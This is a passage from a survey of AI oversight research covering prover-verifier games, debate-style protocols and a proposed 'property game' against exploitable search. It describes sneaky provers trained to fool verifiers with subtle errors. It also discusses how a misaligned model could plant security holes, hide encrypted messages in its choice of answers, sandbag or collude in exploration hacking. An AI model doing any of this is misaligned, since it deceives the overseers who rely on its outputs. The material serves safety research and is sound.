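They prove that gradient descent, in which each network improves its strategy in small steps, reaches the good equilibrium here when both networks learn together, at least if the verifier learns faster and the prover starts by using every message some of the time. Since "1" only ever accompanies an input of 1, the verifier soon learns to accept it. The prover then sends "1" more often when it can and uses blanks to hide inputs of 0, so a blank becomes evidence that the input is 0. Once the prover sends "1" for 90% of the ones and a blank for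 90% of the zeros, an input sent with a blank has only a 10% chance of being 1. The prover therefore gains by sending "1" for the remaining ones too. If the prover commits first, the same procedure leads it to send only blanks.

The networks behaved as the theory predicted when they learned together. The verifier had found the right rule after about 400 iterations.

The visual search task, FindThePlus, used 10-by-10-pixel images, each containing one plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier had to name the colour but could process only part of the image. The prover saw the whole image and sent a list of 32 numbers, which the verifier converted into places to look. The networks learned to use this message to send a position, although the rules didn't require it. When the image contained a plus of the colour the prover was defending, the prover directed the verifier to it. When it didn't,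 the prover sent the position of the patch that most resembled one, and the verifier rejected it.

### Attacking a frozen verifier

High accuracy during training doesn't show that a verifier checks evidence. It may have learned to spot a habit of this particular prover, such as a number that is slightly larger whenever the prover is lying. A new prover might not have that habit. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways:

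- They went on training the prover against it, for 500 more steps in the erasure task.
- They adjusted each message directly with an optimisation algorithm, to make the verifier as likely as possible to accept.

For comparison, they ran the same attacks on verifiers trained with a cooperative prover, which they always rewarded for helping the verifier find the true answer.

| Task | Verifier's training partner | True claims accepted | False claims rejected, further-trained prover | False claims rejected, optimised messages |
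|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure channel | Adversarial prover | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Erasure channel | Cooperative prover | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| FindThePlus | Adversarial prover | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| FindThePlus | Cooperative prover | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Anil and colleagues label the figures for false claims both "precision" (the share of accepted claims that are true) and "specificity" (the share of false claims that the verifier rejects). The zeros make sense only as specificity, because a verifier that accepts everything when half the claims are true has a specificity of 0% but a precision of 50%.

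The cooperative verifiers were easy to fool because they had trained without a dishonest prover. A cooperative pair can adopt any signal for yes, even a blank, and a dishonest prover can then send the same signal. More informatively, the adversarially trained verifiers withstood stronger attacks than those they had trained on. However, the FindThePlus figures come from the best point in the best of four training runs, and the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. Anil and colleagues also note that the verifier might accept false proofs that neither attack found.

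The frozen test, which freezes the verifier and lets the prover respond, can also show whether training has reached the equilibrium Anil and colleagues wanted. Computing how the prover would respond to every change in the verifier takes a lot of computation, so they trained the two networks as if both moved at the same time. That kind of training can end at the bad equilibrium, in which the verifier ignores the prover.

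### One framework for debate and prover-verifier games

Hammond and Adam-Day (ICLR 2025) describe debate and the 2021 game as versions of a single game. A designer chooses how many provers and verifiers take part, who receives whose messages, who speaks when and what each is rewarded for. One verifier makes the final decision and is rewarded for being right. The verifiers must be unable to solve the problem alone, any prover must be able to solve it, and the interests of provers and verifiers must differ at least partly. In this framework, debate is a game with two provers rewarded for opposite verdicts, and the judge is a verifier that can learn.

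They also found a weakness in the 2021 theory, which covers only verifiers that never make mistakes. Interactive proofs get much of their power from allowing a small chance of accepting a false claim. Without it, they can handle only problems in NP. If the verifier can make mistakes, the equilibrium of the 2021 game might not be a valid proof system, because the game averages its losses over inputs.

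Suppose a verifier can choose between two checkers. The steady checker is right 80% of the time on every input. The uneven checker is right 99% of the time except on one kind of faulty program, which makes up 1% of inputs and which it accepts 99% of the time. The average loss is 0.32 bits for the steady checker and 0.08 for the uneven one, so the verifier does better in the 2021 game with the uneven one. But repeating the steady checker's test and taking the majority verdict can make its errors as rare as desired, while doing the same with the uneven checker would make it more certain to accept the faulty program.

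Hammond and Adam-Day's main new protocol, called nip for "neural interactive proof", replaces the averages with worst cases:

$$L_{\text{verifier}}=W_{\text{yes}}+W_{\text{no}}\qquad L_{\text{prover}}=W_{\text{yes}}-W_{\text{no}}$$

$W_{\text{yes}}$ is the verifier's highest chance of error on any input whose true answer is yes, and $W_{\text{no}}$ is the same for inputs whose true answer is no. The verifier's loss is now 0.4 with the steady checker and 1 with the uneven one. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a pair of strategies is a valid proof system exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium of this game when the verifier commits first. The verifier can also question the prover over several rounds, whereas in the 2021 game it could only read one message.

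The framework also includes Merlin-Arthur classifiers, which Wäldchen and colleagues proposed. The table lists the problems that each protocol can handle in theory, if the provers have unlimited computing power.

| Protocol | Provers | How it works | Problems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 game | One | The prover sends one message | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | One helpful, one unhelpful | One of them, chosen at random, shows a feature of the input, and the verifier may answer "not sure" | MA |
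| Debate | Two, opposed | Each argues for a different verdict | PSPACE |
| nip | One | The verifier asks questions | PSPACE |
| mnip | Two, on the same side | The verifier questions them separately and compares their answers | NEXP |

Debate and nip look equally powerful here, but nip's rating relies on Shamir's theorem, which doesn't carry over to tasks that depend on human judgement. Only debate keeps the same power on those tasks.

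Two more protocols add zero knowledge to nip and mnip, so that the verifier learns the answer and nothing else. This might stop someone from copying a model by asking it many questions. A second verifier tries to extract extra information, while a simulator tries to produce the same conversation without access to the prover. If the simulator succeeds, the conversation revealed nothing beyond the answer.

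### Matching graphs and checking code

Hammond and Adam-Day first tested the protocols on deciding whether two graphs of about ten nodes are the same apart from their labels. They limited the verifier's design so that it could not reach full accuracy alone.

With nip, the verifier learned to recognise matching pairs almost perfectly. The 2021 game, debate and mnip brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, which can be solved by a simple method in which the verifier picks a point in one network and the prover finds its counterpart in the other. A verifier that can't ask questions can't use this method, and it is harder to learn with two provers. The result shows that asking questions can help, but it is weak evidence for ranking the protocols in general.

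In Hammond and Adam-Day's second experiment, GPT-4o presented arguments about Python programs to the weaker GPT-4o-mini. The data came from 4,877 programming problems, each with one correct solution written by a person and one solution in which GPT-4o-mini inserted a subtle bug. The typical bug changed seven characters. Over eight rounds, they fine-tuned each model on the conversations in which it earned a reward.

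Every protocol was more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The gain was largest for nip and mnip, at about 11%. To estimate worst-case performance, Hammond and Adam-Day ran ten conversations about each program and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. Most protocols did much better than the solo verifier on this measure, and mnip did best.

Debate did less well because its verifier rejected too many correct programs. Hammond and Adam-Day suspect this happened because one debater only has to point to a single bad line, while the other has to defend the whole program. The training method made the bias worse. Suppose a verifier is given 100 correct and 100 faulty programs and rejects 90% of each. It correctly rejects 90 faulty programs and correctly accepts 10 others. If the researchers train it only on these correct verdicts, 90% of its examples are rejections.

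They tried to fix this by replacing the verifier's verdict with the true answer in 80% of the training conversations at first, then gradually reducing the share to zero. Every protocol then had fewer programs that the verifier always misjudged, and debate did particularly well. The solo verifier also became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little. Part of the original 11% gain therefore probably came from a training method that limited the solo verifier's accuracy.

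One of the published debates, from before training, shows how little a verifier may check. The program had to choose numbers so that the average of certain medians fell between 3 and 5. The prover arguing for rejection listed ten medians as a warning that the average could fall outside this range. Those medians average 4.4, within the range, but the verifier still rejected the program.

### What the toy tasks leave untested

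In the code experiment, the prover defended programs it had not written, and the bugs came from a weaker model. An untrusted model that wrote its own code could choose a bug it knew how to explain away. Neither the 2021 experiments nor these tested a prover that controls both the answer and the argument for it.

The researchers also knew the right answer to every question, from the colour of a plus sign or from running a program's tests. They did not test whether a verifier trained on such questions can judge work that has no answer key. Both 2021 tasks had an obvious method of checking, and Anil and colleagues proposed problems without a known method as a next step.

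Training also falls short of the theory. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding an adversary that searches for the inputs on which the verifier does worst, but their experiments didn't include one. The experiments also left out the more advanced methods for finding an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first. Hammond and Adam-Day write in their conference slides that there is "still much progress to be made on training algorithms". They warn against treating the current methods as a guarantee of safety, and warn that a prover trained to mislead a verifier might also learn to manipulate people.

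Writing the verifier by hand avoids relying on a learned one. Zhang and colleagues describe self-proving models, developed by Amit and colleagues, in which a fixed verifier queries the model about each answer it gives after deployment. But Chen and colleagues point out that this work covers computations that already have interactive proofs, which excludes most tasks that depend on human judgement.

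The messages in the 2021 experiments were single symbols or lists of numbers, so the experiments could not show whether a person could follow the evidence. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using language models that write out their solutions in words.

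## Training on mathematics with helpful and sneaky provers

A solution is legible if someone less capable than its author can tell whether it is correct. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a game could make a language model's solutions to grade-school mathematics problems more legible. They used models from the GPT-4 family and trained one to write solutions that a small model could check, hoping that people would find them easier to check too.

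### Right answers that are hard to follow

The researchers first trained a model without a game, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer. The model became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. They also took longer, and their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking matters most.

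### One round of the game

Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems to a standard set of grade-school word problems with known answers. They trained the prover on half of the combined set and the verifier on the other half, so that the two never trained on the same problem.

A single model plays two provers, and its prompt tells it which role to take. The helpful prover earns its reward by convincing the verifier of correct solutions, and the sneaky prover by convincing it of incorrect ones. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw, supposedly as a study aid for the user. Each round has four steps:

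1. The researchers collect solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect. In the first round they have only the original prover's solutions, whose errors are honest mistakes.
2. They train a fresh copy of the small verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
3. They freeze this verifier and train a fresh copy of the prover against it in both roles.
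4. They stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, and add the new solutions to the data for the next round.

The verifier learns from pairs. If it gives two solutions to the same problem the scores $V_1$ and $V_2$, the training method reads the gap as a probability:

$$\Pr(\text{solution 1 is the better one})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_1-V_2)}}$$

Scores of 1.0 and 0.5 imply a probability of 62%. If solution 1 is correct and solution 2 isn't, training widens the gap.

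The verifier trains on the tricks that fooled it in earlier rounds, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones. Early in training, the prover could fool the verifier with nonsense. One high-scoring solution to a problem about a lemonade stall discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's relatives. A later problem involved painting 1,150 square feet across three rooms with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The sneaky solution was orderly and almost entirely right, but it gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its answer was four gallons instead of three.

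### Two ways to reward the provers

The reward that worked best compares each solution with others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. Let $V'$ be the solution's score minus the average score of that group. A solution fits its role if it is correct and the prover is helpful, or incorrect and the prover is sneaky. The reward, which Kirchner and colleagues call signed relative convincingness, is

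$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\-V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\-1 & \text{if } V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

A second version, correctness-gated convincingness, pays the raw score $V$ if the solution fits the role and a fixed −2 if it doesn't.

In one of the problems, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round of training correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then gave 5 × 9 as 36. Suppose the verifier scores the correct solution 1.0 and the wrong one 0.5, and the average in each group is 0.2.

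| Solution | Prover's role | Relative reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (correct) | Helpful | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| 45 (correct) | Sneaky | −0.8 | −2 |
| 36 (incorrect) | Helpful | −0.3 | −2 |
| 36 (incorrect) | Sneaky | +0.3 | +0.5 |

The two rewards differ more when the verifier detects the bad multiplication. Suppose the verifier gives the wrong solution a score of −0.4. Under the relative reward, the sneaky prover now gets −1, which is worse than the −0.8 it would get for a convincing correct solution, so it has to stay convincing while it learns to be wrong. Under the gated reward it gets −0.4, far better than the −2 for a correct solution, so it can start by writing wrong solutions and learn to make them convincing later.

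The gated reward led the sneaky prover to give wrong answers sooner than the relative reward did, and to become convincing more slowly. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers settled into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style without checking the mathematics. They trained a very small model to classify which prover had written a solution. With the gated reward, it could tell the provers apart throughout training. With the relative reward, it could tell them apart by the end of the first round, but its accuracy was close to chance by the last round.

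### What the theorem guarantees

Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they belong to an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first. Write $v(x,z)$ for the verifier's score, now between 0 and 1, for solution $z$ to problem $x$, and $h(x)$ for the helpful prover's solution. The two properties are:

- **Completeness:** for every problem $x$, $h(x)$ is correct and $v(x,h(x))=1$.
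- **Soundness:** for every problem $x$ and every incorrect solution $z$ that a prover could write, $v(x,z)=0$.

The proof resembles the one for the 2021 game. A verifier that commits first can choose to check perfectly, so its loss at equilibrium must be zero. It therefore cannot give a positive score to any wrong solution the sneaky prover could submit. The helpful prover always does better with a correct solution than with an incorrect one, and a verifier with zero loss gives the correct solution a score of 1.

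The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The provers can follow any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem.
- Every problem comes up with some probability and has at least one correct and one incorrect solution.
- A solution that fits the prover's role always earns more than one that doesn't, and among those that fit, a more convincing one earns more.
- As in the 2021 theorem, the verifier is able to judge every solution perfectly.

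Real language models choose their words partly at random and can follow only some of the possible rules. No theorem guarantees that training will reach the equilibrium. The relative reward also violates the third assumption, since it can give −1 to an unconvincing solution that fits the role and −0.8 to a convincing one that doesn't. The gated reward satisfies that assumption, but training with it worked less well.

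The theorem also guarantees little about explanations, because "correct" here means only that the final answer matches the known one. A verifier that solved every problem itself and read only the last line would satisfy the theorem, and the helpful prover could then write only "45". The prover has a reason to show its work only if the verifier is too weak to judge the answer without it.

### How large the verifier should be

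The researchers measured the verifier's size by its pretraining compute relative to the prover's. Training went similarly for verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. In each round the helpful prover solved more problems, though its accuracy fell slightly towards the end, possibly because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover. In later rounds the sneaky prover needed more training to make its wrong solutions convincing.

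Training was unstable when the verifier was one ten-thousandth of the prover's size. The prover produced long strings of phrases about introducing "useful notations", followed by wrong arithmetic. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust from round to round, and the prover solved problems well but wrote illegible solutions. This may be because a strong verifier doesn't need the explanation. Kirchner and colleagues suggest another cause, that a prover similar to the verifier can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. They also warn that better training settings might have helped in both cases.

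The sneaky prover's slower progress doesn't by itself show that the verifier improved, because the shared weights might have slowed its learning. The researchers therefore trained separate attackers that played only the sneaky role. One was trained with the relative reward, another with the gated reward, and a third with the verifier's score as its reward, whether or not its answer was correct. The third attacker succeeded if it learned to score well while getting fewer than 20% of its answers right.

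After the first round, none of them found a way within 8,000 training steps to fool a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. Two of the three could still fool a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until round 4. Larger verifiers were harder to fool, and attacks generally took longer in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues describe their attacks as far from complete. For example, they didn't try attacks that use the verifier's internal workings.

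### What people could check

In the main human study, 75 contractors judged solutions without a calculator or scratch paper, again with 45 seconds for each. After leaving out four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training, so accepting every solution would have scored 50%.

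As the game went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster. By the end, these solutions were as legible as those of the original model, which had learned from mathematics written by people, and far more of them were correct. When a model was trained for correctness alone, people became less accurate and slower at judging its solutions. These results are the main evidence that making solutions more legible to a small model also makes them more legible to people, which surprised the researchers.

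The wrong solutions in this study were mistakes by a prover trained to give correct solutions. The evidence on deliberate deception comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten contractors had a minute to judge each solution. They caught a fairly high share of the sneaky prover's wrong solutions, but a smaller share in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could have caused some of the decline, though practice would have had the opposite effect.

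If the decline is real, the game makes honest solutions easier for people to check while teaching the same model to write false ones that are harder to catch. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky solutions to train models that criticise other models' work. A developer would also need to make sure the released model never took the sneaky role.

Separate helpful and sneaky roles may matter for making solutions easier for people to judge. In a variant without these roles, the prover was trained only to convince the verifier, and its wrong solutions were added to the next round's training data. The verifier became harder to exploit, but in the pilot, people's accuracy in judging the solutions didn't improve significantly from round to round.

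### The price of legibility

Training with the game produced only about half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the final accuracies at about 60% with the game and 80% without it.

Some of the loss of accuracy may arise because, in this experiment, the steps the model wrote to solve a problem were also its explanation to the verifier. A model that has to keep its working tidy may be less free to try several approaches or double back. Kirchner and colleagues therefore think they may have overestimated this loss. They suggest letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to turn the result into a clear justification. They add that training a model's working to look good might also teach it to hide its intentions.

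### Fixing the solver and training a translator

Kim and Lee, at the Korean university KAIST, built a game of this kind in February 2026. They first train a solver only for correctness, then leave it unchanged. A translator rewrites the solver's output for a small verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. In its sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and must argue for a different one.

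Kim and Lee also change the definition of completeness. They require only that the verifier accept the translation whenever the answer is correct, whereas Kirchner and colleagues require the prover to solve every problem correctly. The new definition is more realistic for a model that gets some problems wrong. They prove that when the verifier commits first, the equilibria are exactly the cases in which the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound in this sense.

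When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator of the theorem gets a higher reward for making the wrong answer convincing, just as the sneaky one does. The training reward is meant to prevent this by turning a high score into a penalty when the solver is wrong, but it also gives −2 for any score at or below the average of a group of four translations. The scores are rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, so none of the four can be more than about 1.7 above the average. A translation that makes a wrong answer more convincing than average therefore gets a penalty of at most about 1.7, while a less convincing one gets a penalty of 2.

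The solver and translator started from Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from 2023, and the verifier from the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. Kim and Lee ran eight rounds and tested the models on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the legibility tax on accuracy almost disappeared. This is less impressive than it looks, because the faithful translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and tells the translator to end with it. The ordinary game also did worse than at OpenAI, achieving about 27% of the gain from training for correctness instead of about half. Kim and Lee used different models and stopped that game in its fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no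 longer catch up. They note that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain some of the gap.

Kim and Lee ran no human study, so they didn't test whether the translations are easier for people to check. They observe that the faithful translations became shorter and more structured, but one of their examples suggests that shorter isn't always clearer. In this example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculates today's number as 126 and then gives the answer as 168, without showing the addition of 42 and 126. The sneaky translator also calculates 126, but gives that as its answer. The two arguments are essentially the same up to the last line, so a reader has to do the missing addition to see which is right.

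Both translations can be good moves in the game because the verifier's training labels depend only on the final answer. If the verifier can do the last step itself, the translator isn't penalized for leaving it out.

### Where the method may not carry over

Both games need an answer key, as the 2021 game did, and here the researchers also use it to check whether a prover has stayed in its role. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many kinds of problems with known answers would also write legible solutions to problems whose answers nobody knows, but they trained on one dataset and didn't test this. For problems without an answer key, they suggest the verifier could check whether separate solutions agree, though a model can repeat the same mistake across solutions.

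Grade-school problems also have short, standard solutions. A person can read most of one in 45 seconds, and a single wrong step is usually visible. The obfuscated arguments that defeated human debaters were long, and neither side could find the flaw. The sneaky prover usually had only a simple error to hide, so these experiments don't show whether a small verifier could handle long, obfuscated arguments.

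The verifier trained only against versions of one prover. Kirchner and colleagues likewise limit their definition of soundness to provers from the same model family, arguing that a developer only needs to trust the kind of model whose answers it uses. That is reasonable as long as the model stays the same, but a later model, or one trained differently, might use tricks that this prover never tried. A model could also engage in exploration hacking by holding back its most effective deceptions in the sneaky role.

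The prover can also send only one message, as in the 2021 game, and Hammond and Adam-Day criticise the experiment for inheriting that game's theoretical limits. Kirchner and colleagues expect that a verifier able to ask questions would learn from far fewer examples. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), the prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. The verifier questions these claims over several rounds before accepting or rejecting the proof. If the prover changes its answer under questioning, the system doesn't treat the result as high-confidence, even if the verifier accepts the proof. However, the game doesn't train either model.

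### Images, science and law

Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, do train the players, on classifying images. An existing model first converts each image into a list of concepts, such as the objects in it and their colours. The game is then a Merlin-Arthur classifier, in which the helpful prover, Merlin, and the unhelpful one, Morgana, each pick a few concepts from the list to show the verifier, Arthur. If $S$ is Merlin's selection, $\hat S$ is Morgana's, $A$ is Arthur's answer, $y$ is the true class and $\bot$ means that Arthur abstains, then

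$$\text{completeness}=\Pr[A(S)=y]\qquad\text{soundness}=\Pr[A(\hat S)\in\{y,\bot\}]$$

Both measures are needed, since a verifier that always abstained would be perfectly sound but useless. The method was more accurate than standard concept-based classifiers and than earlier games played on pixels, which work poorly on large images. It also made the classifier less reliant on misleading shortcuts in the training data. But Morgana can only select from a list that the researchers' system produced, while a sneaky prover that writes in words can make up evidence, which makes the verifier's job harder.

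None of these studies repeated the helpful and sneaky training on advanced science or law. However, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured how useful strong models' reasoning is to weak models in harder subjects. They took 84,396 pieces of reasoning by 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. They showed two small models a growing share of each piece and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. A high average success rate across these shares means that the reasoning helps from early on.

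The most accurate of the 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th on this measure. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best-performing and most concise models rank lowest, but Kimi-K2-Thinking was third in accuracy and first in usefulness. Across all 12, accuracy and usefulness had a weak negative correlation (−0.39). Usefulness helped predict how well weak models could check the reasoning in mathematics and logic, but it predicted this less well when the reasoning relied on facts.

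## The property game: a hidden property and an answer that must survive it

Debate and prover-verifier games are meant to reward correct answers. But a task can have many correct answers, and a model can choose among them to serve a goal of its own. The property game is an attempt to prevent this. Pfau and Irving (2025) proposed it in *Unexploitable search*, where they call it unexploitable search and name the challenger Bob and the solver Alice.

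### The exploitable search problem

Suppose a developer asks a model for a program that reads customer records. Ten versions pass every test, but one relies on a software package with a security hole. An honest model might occasionally pick that version by accident, while a misaligned model, whose goals differ from the developer's, could pick it every time. Training would not discourage this because all ten versions earn the same reward.

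Pfau and Irving call this the exploitable search problem. They assume the developer already has a method, such as debate, for rewarding correct answers, and that one bad answer does little damage. The danger comes from choices that serve the same hidden goal over many tasks.

Let $R(x,y)$, a number between 0 and 1, be the visible reward for giving answer $y$ to task $x$. The solver has to keep its average reward within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best that it can achieve in practice. Within that limit, it could misuse its freedom in two ways:

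- It could pursue a second, secret reward $S$, for example by planting security holes.
- It could use its choice of answer to send a hidden message.

With ten equally good answers, each choice can carry $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. A thousand tasks could carry 3,300 bits, enough for about 400 characters of text. Pfau and Irving care mostly about the secret reward, but the hidden message is easier to define because its definition doesn't have to involve $S$. Blocking the hidden message would also largely block the secret reward, since a solver whose choices can't carry information can't easily steer them towards a goal.

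Their own example is a model that gives sound advice on which experiments to run but systematically fails to mention things the researchers have overlooked. A commenter objected that this is really sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. If judges compared two pieces of advice and only one mentioned the oversight, they would prefer that one, so the model would get less reward for leaving it out. The commenter thought the central case was an answer that does well on everything people can check but contains something subtly harmful.

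One author replied that the problem differs from sandbagging in two situations. In the first, a model may easily find a harmful answer but be unable to find an explanation of the harm that people would recognise. In the second, each step may look harmless because the harm depends on a combination of many steps, which no single check covers.

### The rules

The game is zero-sum and has four steps:

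1. The challenger sees the task, chooses a property and hides it from the solver.
2. The solver gives an answer.
3. If the property doesn't catch the answer, the solver wins.
4. If the property does catch it, the challenger tries to write an answer that earns a similar visible reward and that the property doesn't catch. The challenger wins if it succeeds, and the solver wins if it fails.

A property here is a classifier, a rule that sorts answers into two groups. Pfau and Irving label the group it catches "evil", but the property need not involve harm. It could be "uses a loop" or "is longer than a page".

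The property has to stay hidden because a solver that knew it would give an answer the property doesn't rule out. The challenger also has to choose the property before seeing the answer. Otherwise it could pick one that rules out only that answer, and would win whenever an equally good alternative existed. The fourth step keeps the challenger from winning with a property that rules out every answer, since the challenger would then have no answer of its own to offer.

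These steps don't penalise a poor answer that happens to survive the property. Training would therefore have to keep rewarding answer quality alongside the game, and Pfau and Irving don't specify how to combine the two.

### Ten equally good answers

In the example with ten programs, the challenger does best with a property that catches nine of them and spares one. It can always write the spared program itself, so the solver wins only by having given that one. If the solver gives program $i$ with probability $p_i$, a challenger that knows these probabilities spares the least likely program, and

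$$\Pr(\text{solver wins})=\min_i p_i\le\frac1{10}$$

A solver that always gives the insecure program never wins. If it gives that program half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the other nine, it gives each of those nine with probability 1/18. The challenger then spares only one of the nine, so the solver wins 1 time in 18. A solver that chooses uniformly among all ten wins 1 time in 10 whatever the challenger does, and no other strategy guarantees as much.

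The challenger has to randomise too. If it usually spared the same program, the solver would learn to give that one. In the only equilibrium, the solver chooses uniformly among the ten programs and the challenger chooses uniformly which one to spare.

In the original post, Pfau and Irving write the challenger's properties as $\mathbf 1[Y=y_i]$, which equals 1 for a single answer $y_i$ and 0 for all others. Here 1 must mean that the answer survives, because in their proof they count the answers that survive each property. If 1 meant "caught", each property would catch only one program in ten, so a uniform solver would win 90% of the time and the challenger could do better by choosing properties that catch more programs.

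Random choice makes it hard to coordinate flaws. Suppose an attack works only if five programs in a row contain matching weaknesses, and one of the ten versions of each program has the right one. A misaligned solver that is free to choose succeeds every time, while one that chooses uniformly at random succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. Randomising helps much less if any one flaw is enough. If half of the versions of each program contain a usable flaw, the chance that at least one of the five chosen programs has a flaw is 97%.

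The game also controls only how often each answer appears, not what determines the choice. A solver could encrypt a message with a key the challenger doesn't have, producing digits that look random, and use each digit to pick one of the ten programs. Every program would appear one time in ten, yet anyone with the key could read the message. Pfau and Irving set aside the hidden-message version of the problem and analyse the game only for secret rewards.

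### The assumption that bad answers have good neighbours

Choosing uniformly among high-scoring answers is safe only if enough of them are good. Pfau and Irving start with the modest goal of keeping the probability of a bad answer down to one half. To reach it, they assume that near every bad answer there is a good one with a similar visible reward (the symmetric solutions assumption). This would hold, for example, if removing one or more subtle flaws from any bad answer would make it good without lowering its score much.

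Pfau and Irving conclude that at least half of a uniform solver's answers are good. That follows if each bad answer has a good neighbour of its own, but not if many bad answers share one. For example, a program with three places where a flaw could go unnoticed has eight versions, one for each combination of flaws, and only one is clean. All seven flawed versions have the clean one as a neighbour, so the assumption holds, yet a uniform solver writes a flawed program seven times in eight. Pfau and Irving say that a fuller analysis would have to define "near", and it would also have to count the neighbours.

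### Why a reward for variety isn't enough

There is a simpler way to make a model less predictable, which is to pay it for variety. Many reinforcement learning methods add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

GFlowNets, a related family of methods, train a model to give each answer with a probability proportional to its reward. A model that reached this target exactly would have no preference among equally good answers to exploit. With unlimited computing power, the property game doesn't improve on this, because its equilibrium is also a uniform choice among equally good answers.

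Pfau and Irving expect that real training will usually fall short of the ideal, and a model can then get most of an entropy bonus without becoming safer. Suppose a program has 20 variables, each with ten suitable names, and one place where a security hole could go. Choosing all the names at random gives about 66.4 bits of entropy, and choosing at random whether to include the hole adds 1 bit. A solver that varies the names and always includes the hole therefore gets 98.5% of the maximum entropy.

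Theoretical computer science has a standard way to force a random choice, but it doesn't work here. In this method, the developer picks a random hash function, which turns any answer into a string of $k$ bits that look random, and accepts only answers whose string is all zeros. With 1,024 good answers and $k=10$, about one good answer passes, and the solver can't choose which. The developer can also estimate how many good answers there are by raising $k$ until the reward drops.

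The solver needs about $2^k$ attempts to find the surviving answer. For ten bits, that is only about a thousand. But a model could hide things in the spacing, comments and variable names of hundreds of lines of code, so $k$ might have to be in the thousands. Even $k=1{,}000$ would take around $10^{301}$ attempts.

Pfau and Irving credit David "Davidad" Dalrymple with the idea of using a game to control entropy instead. They hope a challenger will learn to concentrate on the choices that matter.

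### Short prompts as properties

To steer the challenger towards those choices, Pfau and Irving suggest limiting it to properties that a short prompt can express. A base model, which has been trained only to predict text, then does the sorting. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the base model gives to answer $y$ for task $x$, and let $p(y\mid x,e)$ be the probability once it has also read the challenger's prompt $e$. The property catches the answer if

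$$p(y\mid x,e)<p(y\mid x)$$

The prompt therefore describes the answers that pass. If it reads "the program avoids outside packages", self-contained programs become more likely and pass, while programs that import a package become less likely and fail.

Short prompts leave out much of the irrelevant variety. For example, no short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of 20 variables, so the challenger can't reward the solver for shuffling names. If short prompts can describe every property that matters for safety, and their length grows only logarithmically with the answer's length, Pfau and Irving expect training to converge exponentially faster than with an entropy bonus on the text. Training is also simpler because the two players don't need to hold a conversation.

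The game depends on harmful answers sharing a property that a short prompt can pick out. The challenger would miss a subtle flaw that takes pages to explain. Pfau and Irving also warn that if both players share a misaligned goal, they might collude in exploration hacking, with the challenger avoiding the properties that would expose the solver. They leave open how the game behaves when the players have limited computing power, but suggest starting by allowing the challenger only properties that a logic circuit of limited size can compute.

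### Does the game reward bad answers?

The most serious objection, from a commenter named Ryan, is that the game could make a good model worse. Suppose a task has two equally rewarded answers, a clean program and one with a security hole, and the solver always gives the clean one. If the challenger can express the property "has a security hole", it can probably also express "has no security hole". It picks the second, which the clean program satisfies, and offers the insecure program in its place. The honest solver loses every game until it learns to write insecure programs half the time.

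Ryan saw no way to get from rewarding bad answers half the time to rewarding them almost never, and thought this sank the proposal.

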